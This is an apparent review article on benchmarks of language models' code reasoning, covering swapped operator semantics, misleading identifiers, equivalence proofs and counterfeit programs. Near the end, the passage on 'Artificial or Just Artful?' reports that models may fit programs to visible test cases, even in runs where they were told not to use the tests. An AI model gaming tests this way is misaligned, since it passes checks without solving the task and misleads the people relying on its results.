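In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow rules that conflict with their training. Their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, uses a small C-like language with integer variables, conditionals and loops. Each prompt contains a program and, in most experimental conditions, the language's formal rules, which define how each kind of statement changes the program state.

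The researchers altered the rules in two ways. In the swapped version, operators trade meanings, so that `+` subtracts, `-` adds and `>` means "less than". Under these rules, `count_above` would return −1 for `[3, 5, 5]` and a threshold of 5, because only the 3 would pass the test and `n += 1` would subtract. In the obscured version, letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which rarely appears in training data, replace the operators and keywords.

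The table gives the share of 162 short programs for which a model predicted the final value of every variable.

| Model | No rules given | Ordinary rules | Obscured symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct answers | 32% | 29% | 12% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, written reasoning | 75% | 75% | 56% | 3% |
| QwQ 32B, reasoning model | 93% | 98% | 82% | 71% |
| o3-mini, reasoning model | 94% | 100% | 84% | 41% |
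| GPT-5-mini, reasoning model | 100% | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning model | 93% | 100% | 94% | 97% |

Written reasoning raised Llama's score from 29% to 75% under the ordinary rules but left it at 3% under the swapped ones. Llama evidently worked through the programs using the operators' usual meanings. Most models lost more from swapped meanings than from obscured symbols, although both versions require them to follow the supplied rules. The difficulty therefore comes more from a symbol's old meaning than from having to apply a new one, which supports the researchers' claim that models rely on associations from pre-training.

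Failure on the swapped rules is much weaker evidence that models don't know what programs do. A model that keeps reading `+` as addition has learned the ordinary meaning of `+` very thoroughly and fails to set it aside. The column without rules is a better measure of whether a model can follow a normal program, and the reasoning models in the table score between 93% and 100% there. Gemini 2.5 Pro also handled the swapped meanings almost perfectly, so not all language models have this difficulty. Scores also depended on how the rules were written. Thimmaiah and colleagues used two notations, and QwQ scored 71% on the swapped rules in the notation used for the table but only 7% in the other, which splits execution into smaller steps.

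Long programs were much harder. On machine-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the final state correctly 73% of the time without rules, 69% with the ordinary rules and 26% with the swapped ones. The researchers also asked the models for complete traces of the short programs, including the number of every rule applied. Gemini got at most 35% of these exactly right, and seven of the eleven models got none. One wrong rule number makes a whole trace wrong, so this task tests bookkeeping as well as understanding. GPT-5-mini predicted the final state correctly for 99% of the short programs but wrote a perfect trace for only 20%.

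In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tested whether models failed only because the answers were so long. Their task, PrEx, uses the same language and rules but needs a short answer. The model has to decide whether a program runs without an error and, if it doesn't, name the rule it breaks. They made five faulty copies of each of 491 valid programs, with a different error in each copy: a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, a division by zero, a modulo by zero or the use of an undeclared variable. Random guessing scored between 16% and 18%.

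| Model | Short programs, ordinary rules | Short, swapped | Generated programs, ordinary rules | Generated, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, direct answers | 70% | 57% | 51% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, written reasoning | 99% | 81% | 73% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, reasoning model | 99% | 77% | 89% | 58% |

Marinov and colleagues again conclude that models rely on what they learned in pre-training. On the short programs, though, the losses may come mainly from one type of error. Swapping the operators leaves `break`, `continue`, `%` and variable declarations unchanged. Of the five errors, only division by zero looks different, because it now appears as multiplication by zero. Programs with that error make up 16.7% of the test, so missing nearly all of them would explain most of the 18 and 22 points lost by the two models that reason in writing. The paper does report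 that accuracy on division by zero fell under the swapped rules.

Writing programs in an unfamiliar language is even harder. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) poses the same 80 problems in mainstream languages, where models reach 100%, and in five deliberately strange languages such as Brainfuck, where the best score was 11.2%. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised scores by less than a point. The strange languages are from 340 to more than 60,000 times rarer on GitHub than Python. Most failures were logic errors in the two less rare languages and programs that didn't compile in the three rarest. Models' usual lead in syntax over meaning therefore depends on how much of a language they have read, and with little enough text they fail at syntax too.

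### False names and false comments

*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) lists several studies from 2022 to 2024 which found that code models make more mistakes when names change, and that misleading names often do more harm than random ones. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 17 newer models and more kinds of edit. The models predicted the outputs of functions from CruxEval and LiveCodeBench, and none of the edits changed the correct answer. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when the models answered directly.

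| Edit | CruxEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders instead of names | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Conditions rewritten in a roundabout form | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Useless code inserted | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| All three of these edits | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| Misleading comments | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| Misleading print statements | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| A plausible but false hint | 7.1 | 17.8 |

CruxEval's functions are all called `f`, so there were few informative names to remove. LiveCodeBench's function names often reveal the problem, and without them the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the 17 models tested, fell by nearly 17 points. The roundabout conditions lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on either benchmark, although they change the text of the code considerably. A model that relied only on the code's appearance should have lost more accuracy, so these models were following the conditions to some extent.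 False statements in English lowered accuracy more than any single change to the code did.

Written reasoning reduced the losses but did not eliminate them. Lam and colleagues also tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ 32B, which reason at length before answering. These models resisted most of the edits, but they used two to three times as many tokens to resolve the contradictions, and a false hint could make QwQ write more than 12,000 unnecessary tokens.

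The size of the effect also depends on the model. When Le and colleagues replaced names with placeholders, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on LiveCodeBench outputs fell only from 99.3% to 98.6%, while Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 80.2% to 65.3%. Both did worse, at 91.8% and 56.4%, when the new names were long runs of similar characters. Such names are hard to tell apart, so part of that loss probably comes from mixing up variables and is weak evidence about whether the model can follow a loop.

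They also tested whether the models remembered answers. They gave each program a new input with a different correct output and counted how often a model still gave the output from the original dataset. GPT-4o did this on 13 LiveCodeBench samples with the original names, 5 with names that looked alike, and 2 with misleading names. DeepSeek V3 never did it on LiveCodeBench. Some models therefore use a familiar name to recall a stored answer, and their benchmark scores overstate how well they trace code.

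Two other studies also found that names matter. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* reports lower accuracy on 3,300 Java output-prediction cases after edits that preserved the programs' behaviour. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, models had to infer a variable's type, and changing the variable's name had a smaller effect when nearby code determined the type. Models thus seem to rely on names most when they would otherwise need a longer chain of reasoning. That study tested older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and neither prompting nor fine-tuning removed the effect.

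A model may use a wrong name in its answer even when it has understood the code. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a JavaScript physics simulation in which the force that pushes objects apart was named `attraction`. In readable code, the model corrected such names. After a tool had scrambled the program, the model restored the code but kept the wrong names in all eight baseline runs. In 15 of 17 runs that kept a wrong name, a comment in the same answer described the operation correctly, for instance as a repulsion force.

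Telling the model to check every name against the mathematics made no difference in any of 12 runs. When Guzmán Lorenzo asked for a fresh implementation, the model kept the wrong names in at most 20% of runs. It apparently treated restoring the program as a kind of translation that should keep the original names, although it could work out what the code did. This is a small case study of two programs, and its author scored the comments knowing which names were wrong, but it shows why researchers shouldn't infer what a model understands from the names it writes.

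### Checking that two programs are equivalent

Programmers use models to speed up programs and to translate them into other languages, and the new version has to behave like the old one. Predicting the output for one input can't establish that it does. *EquiBench* (2025), a set of 2,400 program pairs, emphasises that equivalence requires reasoning about all possible inputs. For example, the versions of `count_above` with `>` and `>=` differ only on lists that contain the threshold.

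A bare verdict is also poor evidence, because a model can call two programs equivalent just because they look similar. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, therefore had models write machine-checkable proofs in a format based on relational Hoare logic, a method for reasoning about two programs at once. The model divides the programs into matching fragments and states how the two programs' variables are related before and after each pair runs. A checker tests each claim and whether the relation after one pair guarantees what the next pair needs.

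Loops are the hard part, because the model must find a relation that holds after every pass. Suppose a second version of `count_above` starts `m` at the length of the list and subtracts 1 for each element that is not above the threshold. After every pass, `n` equals `m` minus the number of elements left. At the end no elements remain, so the two results are equal. To find this relation, a model has to understand what both loops do on every list, so tracing one list isn't enough.

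If a model can't prove a step, it may leave the step as an assumption, which the automatic solver cvc5 then checks. Wang and colleagues tested five models on 100 program pairs in each of two small languages. One language has unfamiliar operator symbols, and the other also reverses conditions, so a loop runs while its test is false. All five models reasoned before answering. The table combines results from both languages.

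| Model | Both outputs right on one input | Right verdict on equivalence | Proof accepted at first attempt | Proof accepted with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.5% | 100% | 94% | over 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.5% | 91% | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 63.5% | 86.5% | 53% | 79.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78% | 78.5% | 40.5% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 93.5% | 97% | 40% | about 50% |

The verdicts are the least informative of these scores, because all 200 pairs are equivalent and a model could score 100% by always giving the same answer. Correct verdicts could also rest on faulty arguments. Opus correctly judged that an optimised program for drawing fractals matched the original, but argued that two variables were equal in both programs each time the outer loop began. Wang and colleagues found a run in which, the second time the loop began, the variables were 0 and 0 in one program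 and 5 and 0 in the other. When Opus had to write a checkable proof, it found a correct relation that treats this point as a separate case.

The proof scores also partly measure whether a model knows the proof format. Of the 436 proofs that failed at the first attempt, 170 could not be parsed. Opus's first responses were malformed in 58 of 200 tasks, so its rise from 54.5% to 97.5% comes partly from learning the format. An accepted proof may also contain very little work by the model. In the first proofs that passed, assumptions covered 16.3% of the program statements for Sol but about 94% for Luna and Qwen. Of these proofs, 38 of Luna's 81 and 50 of Qwen's 80 derived nothing and left the entire argument to the solver.

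A solver can therefore replace much of the model's reasoning on programs this short, where the two versions together have a median of 42 statements. But the solver checks loops only up to a limited number of passes, so it establishes an assumption about a loop only within that limit. A proof with a valid relation for the loop covers any number of passes. Sol supplied such relations in 77.1% of its accepted first proofs and Luna in 17.3%.

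The models agreed with the solver on 98.8% of individual steps, but most of those steps were true. They accepted 27 of the 411 claims that the solver refuted, so a developer who wants a guarantee still needs the solver's check.

At least on short programs, altered rules are less of an obstacle for a current model than they were for the 2025 models in PLSemanticsBench. Sol predicted both outputs correctly in 99 of 100 pairs even with the conditions reversed. The comparison is loose because reversing conditions is a smaller change than swapping most of the operators.

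### Judging programs that are almost right

Models often have to judge their own programs, for instance when choosing among several attempts. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) studied "counterfeits", wrong programs that a model wrote and that pass a weak check, such as a small share of the tests. One counterfeit was supposed to find out whether any two strings in a list have the same length. It paired the list with itself, so it compared each string only with itself and returned true for every non-empty list.

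Gu and colleagues tested models on equal numbers of correct programs and counterfeits, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. After reasoning in writing, CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 judged about 60% of the programs correctly, and their errors were mostly accepted counterfeits. GPT-4 judged about 80% correctly and didn't share this bias.

The models also had to predict what the programs would return, without seeing the problem description. All except GPT-4 often gave the *correct* program's output instead, in some cases more often than the actual output. For `count_above` with `>=`, this would mean answering 0 when the function returns 2. The models must have recognised what the program was meant to do from its general appearance, but missed the detail that changed its behaviour. This result is among those that best fit the view that models rely on surface patterns.

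Models were no better at judging programs for problems they could solve easily, and no worse at judging their own counterfeits than those of other models. Writing a correct program and recognising a wrong one therefore appear to be different abilities, at least in models of that generation. When Gu and colleagues told a model only that its program was wrong, repairing the program usually worked less often than starting again. Repair can work better when the model sees test results, as it did for the models that Gehring and colleagues trained to use feedback, and the model then doesn't have to predict whether its attempt failed.

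Later reasoning models recognise simple errors much better, with scores of 99% on PrEx's short programs. Like the older models, they still tend to err by calling faulty programs valid. On the programs in PrEx that a language model had translated from C++, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B made 822 mistakes across all conditions, and 695 of them were of this kind. This is the more harmful kind of mistake for a reviewer, because nobody looks further at code that has been passed. An interpreter would catch all five kinds of error, provided the faulty line runs.

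Programmers use static analysis to look for errors in code without running it, partly by working out which functions call which and how data flows between them. *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini, CodeLlama and Jam on drawing up call graphs, syntax trees and data-flow graphs, and found that they did poorly. Training on static analysis didn't improve code generation, summarisation or translation, and training on those three tasks didn't improve static analysis. Poor results on syntax trees matter little in practice, because a parser builds them exactly. Call graphs and data flow are harder for tools too when a program decides only at run time which function to call.

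Finding a security flaw takes more than recognising a known kind of error, because someone has to find an input that makes the program misbehave. The models that Paul and colleagues compared scored almost the same on defect detection. More recently, *Capture the Flags* (2026) tested agents on security challenges that require them to exploit a program's weakness and retrieve a hidden string. The researchers edited the challenges without changing their behaviour and ran 13 model configurations on 16 families of challenges. Inserting extra code had little effect, but scrambling Python programs with an automated tool lowered the success rate significantly, even though the agents could use software tools to investigate.

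When an attack works, running the program confirms it, because the agent obtains the hidden string. A failed attack shows much less, because another input might have succeeded. These challenges are also known to contain a flaw, whereas someone reviewing ordinary software doesn't know whether one exists. Success on them is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would miss a flaw or report one that doesn't exist.

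### Rare inputs, code that can't run and missing specifications

Running a program gives its exact output, but only for the input someone chooses. If a programmer tests the two versions of `count_above` on random lists of ten numbers between 1 and 1,000,000, with a random threshold from the same range, the threshold appears in the list about once in 100,000 tests. A thousand tests would therefore miss the difference 99% of the time. A programmer who knows that `>` and `>=` differ only for equal values can put the threshold in the list and find the difference with one test. A model that understands the operators can likewise make testing far more efficient, even if it never predicts an output.

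A solver can find such an input without being told where to look if it has a correct version to compare against. It would find an element equal to the threshold almost immediately. For larger programs, its limits on loops and running time mean that a person or a model again has to divide up the problem, as Sol and Opus did in their proofs.

When code can't run or is dangerous to execute, a model has to rely on reading it, so the results for prediction apply directly. Current reasoning models can be expected to follow a short, self-contained function almost without error. For programs of several hundred lines, the best score in PLSemanticsBench is Gemini 2.5 Pro's 73%, and the tests include no comparable figure for a 2026 model.

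Tests and proofs also need a standard to compare the program with. When a programmer optimises or translates code, the old version is the standard, but new code may have only a short description that leaves out important details. Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, gave five models 148 hard programming tasks. With only the description, between 15.5% and 24.4% of first attempts passed. When the prompt also contained the tests, the range was 37.2% to 54.7%, including runs where the researchers had told the models not to use the tests.

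The gain may have come from details in the tests that the description left out, such as the exact format of a result, or from the models fitting their programs to the test cases. These explanations are hard to separate when the same tests appear in the prompt and are used for grading. When Ben Sghaier and colleagues showed the models only part of the tests, the gain was smaller but did not disappear. Tests that the model never sees are a better check on whether a program does what its description asks.

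Even hidden tests depend on someone having decided what the right answer is. A request to count the values "over the limit" could reasonably produce `>`, while a request to count those that "reach the limit" calls for `>=`, but people often word requests less carefully. If the request is ambiguous, a model can run both versions and show an input on which they differ, but it then has to ask which result the person wants.
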